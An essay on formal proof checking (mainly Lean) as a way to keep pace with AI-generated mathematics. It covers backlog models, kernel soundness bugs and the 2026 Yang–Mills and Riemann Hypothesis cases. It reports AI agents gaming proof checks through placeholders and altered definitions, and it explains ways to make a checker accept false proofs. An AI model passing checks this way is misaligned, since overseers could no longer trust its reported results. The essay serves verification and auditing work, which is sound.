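# Machine-checkable results as a filter for a growing volume of research

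## When can checking keep pace with a rising volume of results?

A research result is of limited use until somebody competent has checked it, and the number of mathematical results that need checking has begun to rise quickly. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted 47,127 entries in the mathematics listings of arXiv, the server where mathematicians post new papers, between January and August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. Other fields grew too, but mathematics was still 11.9% above a comparison series built from a weighted mix of their listings. The share of authors with at least five submissions in those eight months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%. The method can detect an unusual year but cannot by itself show that AI caused it, though the timing fits. AI's role was clearer in October 2026, when OpenAI put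 more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers online in one night, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

Some new claims are machine-checkable results. They arrive with a certificate, such as a formal proof, that a program can use to decide by a fixed procedure whether the claim passes. In mathematics the program is usually a proof assistant, which checks every inference in proofs that people or AI systems write as code. All the mathematical cases below use the proof assistant Lean. How much such a check helps depends first on how fast results arrive compared with how fast they can be checked.

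### The backlog

Suppose *N* claims arrive each month, an expert needs *a* hours to settle each one, and the experts in the field together have *H* hours a month for this work. They can settle *H*/*a* claims a month, so as long as *N* is greater than *H*/*a*, the queue grows by *N* − *H*/*a* claims each month.

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Each row starts from 700 new claims a month and 1,000 expert hours.

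| What the machine check does | Expert hours per claim | Settled each month | Left waiting each month | Queue after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine check | 20 | 50 | 650 | 7,800 |
| Shortens the expert's work | 2 | 500 | 200 | 2,400 |
| Also rejects 200 claims outright | 2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Even a tenfold saving in expert time leaves 200 claims unchecked each month. To clear all 700 by faster reading alone, the experts would have to finish each one in about 86 minutes. In the last row, a program rejects 200 claims before anyone reads them, which leaves exactly as many as the experts can check. Some of the rejected claims may be true, since a failed formal proof shows only that this proof does not work, but whoever submitted them has to repair the proofs.

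Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, use the same ratio, H/a, and compare it with the rate of production, which is the producer's budget divided by g, the cost of generating one claim with its certificate. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs and reported an inference cost below two thousand dollars per problem. At that price a million dollars buys 500 results, if every attempt succeeds (OpenAI gave no count of failures, as Kallel and El Louadi complain). They expect g to keep falling towards zero but see nothing that would do the same to a, because once Lean has checked the steps, a specialist must still judge whether the formal statement, the exact sentence that the formal proof establishes, means what the claim in words says. The text to read is short, but few people know both the field and the formal language. A referee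 who followed a proof line by line also used to notice whether the theorem made sense, and that second check is lost if nobody reads the lines.

Kallel and El Louadi draw their evidence from two OpenAI releases. In May 2026 the company announced a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and five mathematicians published a digested and verified version the same day. The ten results released in August included a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a question about infinite groups. A critic attacked it within a day, and a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critic. Four weeks later, as far as Kallel and El Louadi could find, no qualified specialist had publicly read the formal statement and explained what it means. Two cases from one laboratory cannot establish a general law, and the May result may simply have attracted more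 interest, but they do show that a valid certificate does not guarantee that a qualified specialist will read the result.

The weaker part of the argument is the step from "a does not fall to zero" to permanent scarcity. Scarcity ends once a falls below H/N, so the outcome depends on how fast a falls compared with how fast N rises. At the growth rate that Nee and colleagues measured, a field that starts in balance and then cuts its expert time per claim tenfold would get about eight years of useful relief before it was back where it started. With releases of 700 papers at a time, the relief would be much shorter. H can also grow. Kallel and El Louadi concede that they hold it fixed only over a timescale of years, and that more mathematicians are learning to read formal statements.

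### Errors among the accepted results

In the model so far, every settled claim is settled correctly. But reviewers make mistakes, and when most submissions are false, even a modest error rate can make a large share of the accepted claims false. If 50 of 1,000 claims are true, a reviewer who accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones will accept, on average, 47.5 true claims (95% of 50) and 47.5 false ones (5% of 950). Half of the accepted claims are then false, even though the reviewer judges 95% of all claims correctly. If half of the 1,000 claims were true, the same reviewer would accept an average of 475 true claims and 25 false ones.

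In general, let p be the share of claims that are true, s the share of true claims that pass, and f the share of false claims that pass. The share of accepted claims that are true is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If 5% of claims are true (p) and reviewers accept 95% of the true ones (s), the share of false claims they accept (f) has to fall to about 1 in 2,000 before 99% of accepted claims are true. A second human review gets partway to that target. If a second reviewer with the same error rates checks the 95 accepted claims, about 45 true ones and 2 or 3 false ones remain. But this assumes that the two reviewers err independently, and plausible but wrong AI-written text may well fool both of them at the same spot.

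Errors also accumulate when results build on one another. If an argument rests on fifty earlier results, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all fifty are correct is 0.99^50, or about 60%. To raise that figure to 99%, each result would need about a 99.98% chance of being correct. The same thing happens inside a single proof. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, calculates that an AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of getting a 1,000-step argument entirely right.

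### A hundred papers a day

Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are completely correct and one contains a subtle error. He says he would not rely on it. He could not build on any of the papers until he had read all 100 to find the bad one, and checking a paper at the edge of a field may not be much easier than writing it. In his view, even 99.999% accuracy would not help, because any error rate above zero makes the tool "unusable" for mathematics unless something separates the good papers from the bad. He would much rather have a system that produces ten papers a year, each with a formal proof.

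Journals print wrong theorems too, but Kontorovich argues that readers of human work have learned to look at the quality of the exposition, whether the author handles the awkward cases, and whether the claim fits with known results. A hundred papers a day from one source, all in the same confident prose, give a reader no such signals. A human author at least believed the proof. Kontorovich quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, who says he feels much less motivated to read AI-written arguments properly because language models will cover over gaps in an argument to reach the result.

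"Unusable" is too strong, because nobody has to read all 100 papers. A mathematician who needs two of them can check those two, and one who only wants ideas to try can use them unchecked, as Kontorovich acknowledges. The damage from an error depends on how much other work builds on the result. A theorem that nothing else uses carries only its own 1% risk of error, but a chain of fifty theorems, each with that risk, has about a 40% chance of containing a mistake. At 99.999% accuracy per result, the same chain would have a 99.95% chance of being sound, which is probably better than much of the existing literature.

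His conclusion still holds because it is hard to know that the system is so accurate. An auditor who reads 300 randomly chosen papers and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. To say with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 papers without finding an error, and start again whenever the developer changes the model. Paying people to read that many papers is unrealistic, so a check that does not depend on the system's track record is very valuable.

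His preferred alternative also has a gap. It changes two things, adding formal proofs and cutting the output from 100 papers a day to ten a year. He also supposes that he has learned to read formal statements well enough to be sure they express what he wants. If the proofs were still formal but the volume went back to 100 papers a day, reading the statements at two hours each would take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working full time.

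### What makes a check scale

To keep pace, a check must use few resources per claim, including the expert time spent on claims that pass. Suppose N claims arrive, the program rejects a share r of them, and each remaining claim takes a hours of expert time. The experts keep up when N(1 − r)a is no more than H, the hours they have available. The check must also accept very few false claims. The larger the share of submitted claims that are false, the smaller the fraction of those false claims it can accept.

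Checking also has to withstand a producer who is trying to get past it. If a false claim has a 5% chance of slipping by a reviewer and every rewording gets a fresh chance, at least one of fourteen attempts is more likely than not to succeed, and an AI system can make fourteen attempts in an afternoon. A proof assistant gives the same verdict on the same code every time, so a producer can't get past it by luck. But the producer can still search for a weaker statement that is easier to prove and sounds like the original.

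Finally, whoever produces a result should prepare its certificate. If the experts have to write the formal proof themselves, a goes up. The requirement also limits volume, because someone who has to spend a month on a certificate will send fewer claims. AI is now weakening that limit. In Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025), a thread on the Lean users' chat forum, Eric Vergo, a former mechanical engineer who describes himself as barely a mathematician, said he had spent about 100 hours prompting an AI coding tool until it produced more than 3,000 lines of Lean. The code compiled, but he would not claim that it proved what it was supposed to, because he did not understand parts of it. He asked whether the community could handle ten such submissions a day, or a thousand.

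Kim Morrison, another participant, responded by proposing a way to reduce how much of each submission a reviewer must read. An AI-generated project would count only if one file held the statement of the main theorem and imported nothing except Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean users review together. A second file would hold the proof of exactly that statement. A simple tool could check this layout, and a human reviewer would open only the first file. Johan Commelin added that people should run the tool on their own computers, so that AI systems could not overload a shared one. Morrison acknowledged that the rule covers only theorems that Mathlib's existing definitions can express.

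### Formal proof as an entry requirement

The same thread had begun with a stricter proposal from a talk by Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University. She proposed that mathematicians should not accept AI-generated mathematical text as a proof until a proof assistant has verified it. She called the idea provocative but said she was happy to defend it. She worried about "vibe proving", in which people prompt a language model until it produces something that looks like a proof, and about the volume of plausible but wrong mathematics that could follow.

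Timothy Chow objected that this sets a double standard. He argued that the origin of a properly vetted argument should not matter, and that mathematicians do not ask each other for formal proofs. Riehl replied that the higher standard was deliberate. A human author can usually supply a missing step when asked, and even when a written human proof contains a mistake, the theorem is often true, so there is more evidence behind a human paper than appears on the page. This is a fair answer, and it makes the compounding calculation above less worrying for human work, because a flawed proof in a chain of fifty does not always mean a false theorem. But that evidence comes from the author's understanding, and Jason Rute asked about mathematicians who find a proof with AI and then understand it fully. Riehl thought that a short argument that is easy in retrospect might not need Lean.

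Chow's other objections are harder to answer because they concern enforcement. Computers already produce parts of many proofs. Chow had served on a prize committee that honoured a proof relying on a Mathematica notebook. He could get one part of the notebook only by emailing an author, and he could not say whether Riehl's rule would cover the proof. If admitting to AI help means months of work with a proof assistant and lying means none, people will lie, and a rule that depends on disclosure will miss the authors it was meant for. Rute had met a doctoral student who was already hiding that a key idea for his thesis came from a language model.

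Two of the suggestions in the thread would reduce the burden on honest authors. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, expected papers in which the author formalizes one intricate part, by rewriting it in the language of a proof assistant, and justifies the rest in the usual way. Riehl agreed, and wanted authors to formalize their most delicate arguments and so take back some of the work that readers now do. Chow came to think that a double standard might be useful, since mathematicians who see no value in proof assistants may take them up as a defence against AI-written papers. He also pointed out that a proof assistant has nothing to check in review articles or position papers, which, by his account, arXiv's computer science section had begun to reject because language models make them too easy to write.

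### Waiting for the check

By September 2026 some researchers were applying a rule like Riehl's to themselves. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on the equations of fluid flow, made three results public with Lean-verified proofs, and that Buckmaster held back a fourth, on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations, because the Lean verification had not finished. The same post describes a new use for Lean as a time-stamp, which lets researchers claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form that others can follow. This helps researchers establish priority but does less for readers. OpenAI announced its own solution of the Navier–Stokes problem that week with a 166-page manuscript. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing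 (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the solution was correct but had so far learned very little from it. The time they spend learning from a proof is additional to the hours counted in the backlog model.

The longest wait so far concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's models produced a proof of existence in ordinary mathematical language on 9 September 2026. The company waited to release anything until the formalization was complete on 16 October, according to its announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University. On 26 October OpenAI announced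 the result and left the material, including a 1,147-page proof, with a committee of five physicists. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), in Hindustan Times, reported that the committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

The committee spent its time checking the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code rather than the steps of the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a series of public statements, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained on 3 November that they were checking whether these matched the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean, while saying of the long written proof that they "do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.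 In their statement of 25 November, they disclosed that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test had been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A proof assistant's kernel, the small core that checks each inference, could not have detected this problem. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed.

In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that OpenAI's proof does not solve half of the prize problem. He says it shows only "weak existence", meaning that a limiting theory exists but its main properties are left open. The official problem description excludes such arguments unless the author also establishes properties such as the mass gap. The committee's finding and Woit's complaint can both be right, because the committee considered whether the theorem concerns Yang–Mills theory, while Woit considers whether it meets the terms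 of the prize. People who know the subject have to judge both questions.

They also disagreed about the delay. The committee compared it to the few days arXiv's moderators spend on a submission. Woit replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicized its claim, so a month of secrecy only kept knowledgeable people from challenging it. An advisory group of mathematicians had also called for immediate release. On 25 November the committee gave way and released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed. It said it would release later material without delay while physicists discuss what the policy should be.

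The 1,147 pages are now public, but there is no verdict on them yet. Douglas and colleagues report that other authors have sent them work on the same theory, which they will review as time permits, and that they cannot promise to get to every submission. This group of five eminent physicists took about two weeks after the announcement to validate the formal statement of one claim.

### Vulnerability reports

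In software security, by contrast, checking reports can burden maintainers even though the claims look easy to test. A vulnerability report asserts that a certain input makes a program misbehave in a way an attacker could exploit, and in principle a maintainer can run the program and see. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free tool for transferring data that many other programs rely on. He wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and that AI-written reports were taking up a growing amount of his volunteers' time. The project ended its cash rewards for reports in January 2026.

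That share of true claims happens to match the worked example above. The incentives were also bad, because a reporter could use a language model to write a detailed report in minutes, with function names and a severity rating, and stood to gain money if it passed. The maintainers had to read the code to find out that the flaw did not exist. Ending the rewards affects N by giving people less reason to send false reports.

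Another remedy is to refuse any report that does not include a working program that triggers the fault. This shifts the work of producing evidence to the reporter and lets a machine test the claim and reject most fabricated reports. Someone must still judge whether a crash on a test machine is a vulnerability, which depends on whether an attacker could cause it in normal use and gain anything by it. Kallel and El Louadi find that even formally verified software needs this kind of judgment, because a proof that the code meets its specification does not establish that the specification captures the security its users need.

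## What does a proof checker establish?

Once people agree on what a formal statement means, a proof assistant can give them much more certainty that it is true than a referee can, provided that the file proves that statement and the checker has no bug that affects the result. In 2026 auditors found many AI-written files that did not prove the statements they were supposed to prove, and several checker bugs turned up that could affect results. In November both conditions apparently held for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that is about 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read.

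### From source code to verdict

A Lean proof begins as source code that mixes mathematical notation with short commands, such as one to simplify an equation or search for a proof. Lean first expands this code into a proof term, which spells out every inference. This step, called elaboration, relies on large, complicated programs. They can use any method to find a proof, because a mistake during elaboration only produces a term that fails the next step.

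The kernel then checks the term. In Lean, every object has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. The kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. Suppose h is a proof that A implies B, and a is a proof of A. Lean treats h as a function that turns proofs of A into proofs of B. The kernel confirms that a has type A and concludes that h(a) has type B, which makes h(a) a proof of B. If a were a proof of something else, the kernel would reject the term.

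Next, the user asks Lean to list the axioms the theorem depends on, which Lean finds by tracing back through everything the theorem uses. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three: that two statements which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that equivalent objects become equal when a definition groups them together. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

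The checks described so far run inside a system that also runs the author's code. Lean source files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a hostile program could tamper with the kernel's memory. To prevent this, a user can export the finished proof as a plain data file that contains no executable code, then replay it through a kernel written by someone else. Two well-known ones are nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, by Mario Carneiro.

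The last step is to confirm that the proof is of the right theorem, which Comparator does automatically. It launched in June 2026, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and works much like the two-file layout that Kim Morrison proposed. A trusted file, called the "challenge", states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof. Comparator builds the submitted "solution" in isolation and exports it. It then checks that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge, with the same definitions and no extra axioms, and passes the proof to one or more kernels.

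### Compiling without proving

Lean lets an author postpone a proof by writing "sorry" in its place. The file still compiles, with a warning, and other proofs can use the unproved theorem as if it were true. An author can also add a new axiom, which may be the claim that needed proving. Both appear in the list of axioms a proof depends on, because Lean records "sorry" as an axiom.

An altered definition does not show up on that list. The Riemann Hypothesis is the claim that, apart from some known exceptions, all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on one line. If an author redefines "zeta" as a function that always equals 1, it has no zeros, so the claim that they all lie on the line is true. The kernel would correctly accept a proof a few words long.

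*Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who think they have a formal proof, describes simpler mistakes. Some users define a statement and think they have proved it. Others leave the file with the main theorem out of the build, so Lean never checks it.

AI systems have often used some of these shortcuts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that in one swarm of AI research agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. In a separate study of one model on one benchmark, auditors rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on a placeholder. We can't infer from these results how often current systems take such shortcuts in general, but both rates are high enough that compiling should count for very little by itself.

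A program can easily catch a placeholder by checking the axiom list, and then reject the file. To catch an altered definition, the program needs a trusted version to compare it with, which Mathlib provides for many standard objects. In a field that Mathlib doesn't cover, the author has to supply the definitions along with the proof, and a person has to read them.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

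The kernel can also have a soundness bug, a flaw that lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug can be enough to "prove" anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

In July 2026 a soundness bug in Lean's kernel let it accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture was false. The proof contained no placeholder, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of the checker nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. This account comes from a postmortem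 by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the forum Tildes.

The bug concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary version of such a type. Any parameter that played no part in the data disappeared from this version, so the kernel never checked the expression the author had supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead to a contradiction. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the invalid expression, so exploiting the bug required a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura classifies the bug as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

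Nanoda checked the position that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof put into that position an expression that the unrepaired nanoda would accept. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and a repaired nanoda had been available for a week. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because its code for these types is a port of the original. The exploit also worked against Comparator, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes for the repaired version of Lean.

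A second kernel, like a second reviewer, helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Independence is a reasonable assumption for accidental errors, but it fails when the kernels share code or make the same mistake, or when someone deliberately looks for a proof that passes both. The second kernel still helped because the false disproof needed two different bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

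Lean FRO's September release notes, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), describe three further routes to a contradiction, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of the resulting false proofs. Another route exploited Lean's count of references to each object in memory, rather than a mistake in the kernel's rules. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's data and obtain a false proof.

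In the same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 giving its blue checkmarks to a few lines of nonsense. The security company exploited a bug in a function that cuts up strings of text, again outside the kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

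Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the Collatz fix, thinks the danger of AI agents exploiting bugs in Lean is mostly theoretical so far. He has not seen an agent try it unless someone had asked it to. Placeholders and altered definitions are therefore the more common problem. But a proof of a famous theorem is a tempting target, and nobody would notice an exploit by reading through millions of lines.

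### Checkers that come with a proof

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging more kernels. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site for comparing them. With more kernels, a programming error is less likely to let a false proof pass all of them, but they all implement the same logic. If that logic contained a contradiction, every kernel could accept a false proof even if none of them had a bug.

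Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker mathematically proven never to accept a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards this for years with lean4lean, but the underlying theory was unfinished. So at the end of July, with Claude's help, Breitner began building a program that would justify each of its own steps in set theory as it ran. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he abandoned it because he judged that the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

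His later checker, con-leche, has a proof that covers the whole program, so it doesn't need to justify every step again for each file. A related checker, con-ron, has one too. Both proofs assume set theory. Some outside assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, so for them this is a minor assumption.

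A proof about a checker's code also does not cover the compiler that translates the code or the computer that runs it. Con-leche is a Lean program, so it depends on Lean's compiler and on its runtime, the supporting code that contained the memory-counter bug. Nanoda does not run on Lean's runtime, which is a good reason to keep using it even though it has no such proof. Lean also depends on an outside library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Since September, its build process has rejected older versions of that library, which contain bugs that could lead to false results. Every checker that reads an exported proof also depends on the program that exported it.

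### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, the AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. Instead of a conventional paper, he released a Lean library of 175,187 files. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

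The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, and a proof would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Suppose that one such claim in a thousand is right. For an accepted proof to have a 99% chance of being correct, the formula in the previous section implies that a check that passes every true claim could pass only about one false claim in 100,000, a rate no human referee comes close to.

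Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the files the same day. The table gives the state of his checks at 22:05 UTC, as he recorded it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean 4.33.1 compiles all 175,187 files | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC |
| Lean's kernel replays every compiled file | Accepts all | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
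| Nanoda checks the exported proof | Accepts | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Con-leche checks the exported proof | Accepts all 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Con-leche compares the theorems with the challenge file | All five match | Finished at 21:19 UTC |
| Lean4lean checks every compiled file | Accepts all, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
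| Lean's kernel checks the exported proof | No verdict yet | Still running |
| Comparator runs from start to finish | Statements and axioms pass; kernels not finished | Still running |

The axiom list contained only the three standard axioms. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one kind of data type in it. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the library's definitions.

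The first two rows would be weak evidence by themselves, because Lean 4.33.1 is older than the September repairs and a malicious file could in principle have exploited one of the bugs they fixed. The nanoda and con-leche results matter more, since nanoda shares little code with Lean and Sutherland built con-leche with a much newer version, Lean 4.36.0. Lean4lean worked from the compiled files, so its result did not depend on the export program.

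Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a Claude product helped to check a proof that Claude had helped to write. He published the logs, the exported proof and a digital fingerprint of each file, so readers do not have to take his word for the results. If they did, Claude's role in both the proof and the checks would be a serious weakness. Anyone whose computer has about 50 GB of memory and enough processors can repeat the con-leche check in a few minutes. Dozens of people compiled the library themselves and obtained the same export, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

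### The statement in Mathlib

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared on 21 November, endorsed by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. It certified both the statement and the proof and declared "full confidence" in the result. It used four criteria from a blog post published eight days before Alpöge's release: the statement is correct, the library compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. By then Lean's official kernel and con-ron had also checked the exported proof.

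The first criterion was easy to meet because Mathlib already contained the Riemann Hypothesis. Put into words, its definition reads:

For every complex number s other than 1 and the negative even integers, if ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The negative even numbers are the known exceptions. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a number there. The condition s ≠ 1 stops that number from affecting the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe this work in a peer-reviewed paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They submitted it in March 2025, about twenty months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adapted the definition to suit his proof.

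To meet the third criterion, volunteers wrote a challenge file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode each confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The whole process took a day. For Yang–Mills theory, where there was no established formal statement to compare with, five physicists had needed about two weeks to become confident in the definitions, even though Alpöge's proof was many times as long.

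The communities' certificate covers only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's library also contains a version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, and Sutherland's comparison covers that theorem too. News reports often call this version the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but it does not extend to all the wider families of L-functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains.

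### The response from mathematicians

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians worldwide. A Lean certificate alone meets none of these conditions, though it should make acceptance easier.

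Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the result "an announcement of historic significance" and expected that understanding the proof would take time. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he told BBC News the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," he said. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" about the solution but found AI's part in it "slightly unsatisfying", and he pointed out that nobody fully understood the proof yet. That includes Alpöge, who wrote in his note, quoted in Mint (2026), that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Rubinstein has since released a draft that explains some of the methods.

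## Does the formal statement match the claim made in words?

The Riemann Hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib contained a formal statement of it long before Alpöge announced a proof. For most new results, researchers have to write the formal statement themselves, and a small mistake can change what the theorem means.

The Kepler conjecture, for example, says that no arrangement of equal spheres can fill more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales led Flyspeck, a project that proved it formally in proof assistants other than Lean. Flyspeck's theorem concerns the part of a packing that lies inside a ball of radius r, where the density is at most

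π/√18 + c/r.

The second term allows for effects near the edge of the ball. If one constant works for all packings, say c = 10, then in a ball of radius 10,000 no packing can exceed the limit by more than 0.001. If each packing may have its own constant, there may be no radius large enough for all of them. If the constant may also change with the radius, the theorem is trivially true, because a density is never above 1, so c = r always works. The formal versions of these three theorems use the same symbols and differ only in whether "there is a c" comes before or after "for every packing" and "for every radius".

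Kallel and El Louadi report that the intended theorem had one constant for all packings, but Hales's version lets the constant depend on the packing, as Scharf pointed out in 2017. This doesn't affect the Kepler conjecture, which concerns one packing at a time, because for any one packing c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows. But a proof assistant would accept either version, and anyone who needed the stronger theorem would have to notice from the order of the words whether the constant depends on the packing.

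### The regress argument

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can, even in principle, confirm that a formal statement S means the same as a question Q that mathematicians ask in words. A program can compare only formal objects, so somebody must first write a formal version of Q. The program may then prove that this version is equivalent to S, but it can't confirm that the version means the same as Q. Adding a third formal version would leave the same problem. At some point a person has to read a formal statement and judge whether it means what mathematicians have in mind.

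The argument is older than Lean. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading it, doubting it, simplifying it, teaching it and using it. They thought that formal proofs about computer programs could never earn this trust, because nobody would read anything so long and mechanical. In 1988 James Fetzer argued in the same journal that a proof can show that a program fits a formal model of a computer, but not that a physical computer behaves like the model, because the relation between the two is not formal. Kallel and El Louadi make a similar argument about the relation between a formal statement and the mathematical question it is meant to express.

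Fetzer's point has held up better. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis when people had read the statement but nobody had read the proof. De Millo and his co-authors would not have expected this.

The regress shows only that nobody can prove a formal statement faithful. There can still be strong evidence that it is, and a human reader's judgment is also only evidence, since people can get a statement's meaning wrong, as programs can.

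### Evidence short of proof

Using library definitions is the easiest way to raise confidence that a formal statement matches the claim. Many people have read Mathlib's definition of a prime number and proved the expected theorems about it, so an auditor doesn't have to check it from scratch. But authors still have to combine the terms into a statement, and they can put the quantifiers in the wrong order.

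Another method is for two people to formalize the claim separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. They are unlikely to make the same slip with a quantifier, though they may share a misunderstanding. Agreement between AI systems is also some evidence of a faithful translation when the systems, like two kernels, make their mistakes independently. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, go too far in holding that it is never evidence because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. But their rule that each system should work from the author's own words and never from another system's code is sensible, since otherwise one misreading will spread to all of them.

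Auditors can also test a definition by proving theorems that should follow from it, as the Yang–Mills committee did. Each proof rules out the wrong definitions that don't imply the theorem. Others may survive, so auditors may need several such tests. Eigner and colleagues add a test that the proof should fail. The auditor changes a hypothesis that ought to matter and runs the check again. If the proof still goes through, the theorem probably isn't the intended one.

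### OpenAI's ten results

Kallel and El Louadi measured the files that OpenAI released with its ten results of August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, so a reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proofs, which are more than 99.7% of the code. The disputed statement about Connes's conjecture is only 223 lines long.

Those lines are hard to audit because OpenAI wrote many of its own definitions, and an auditor has to compare each one with its standard meaning. The twelve statement files contain 218 of these definitions for 38 theorems. The file on spherical codes has 60. The one on the closest vector problem, which matters for some kinds of encryption, has 40, including OpenAI's own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. Two other files have only three each. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, but their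 count does not show how many of the 218 Mathlib could have supplied, or how many are trivial.

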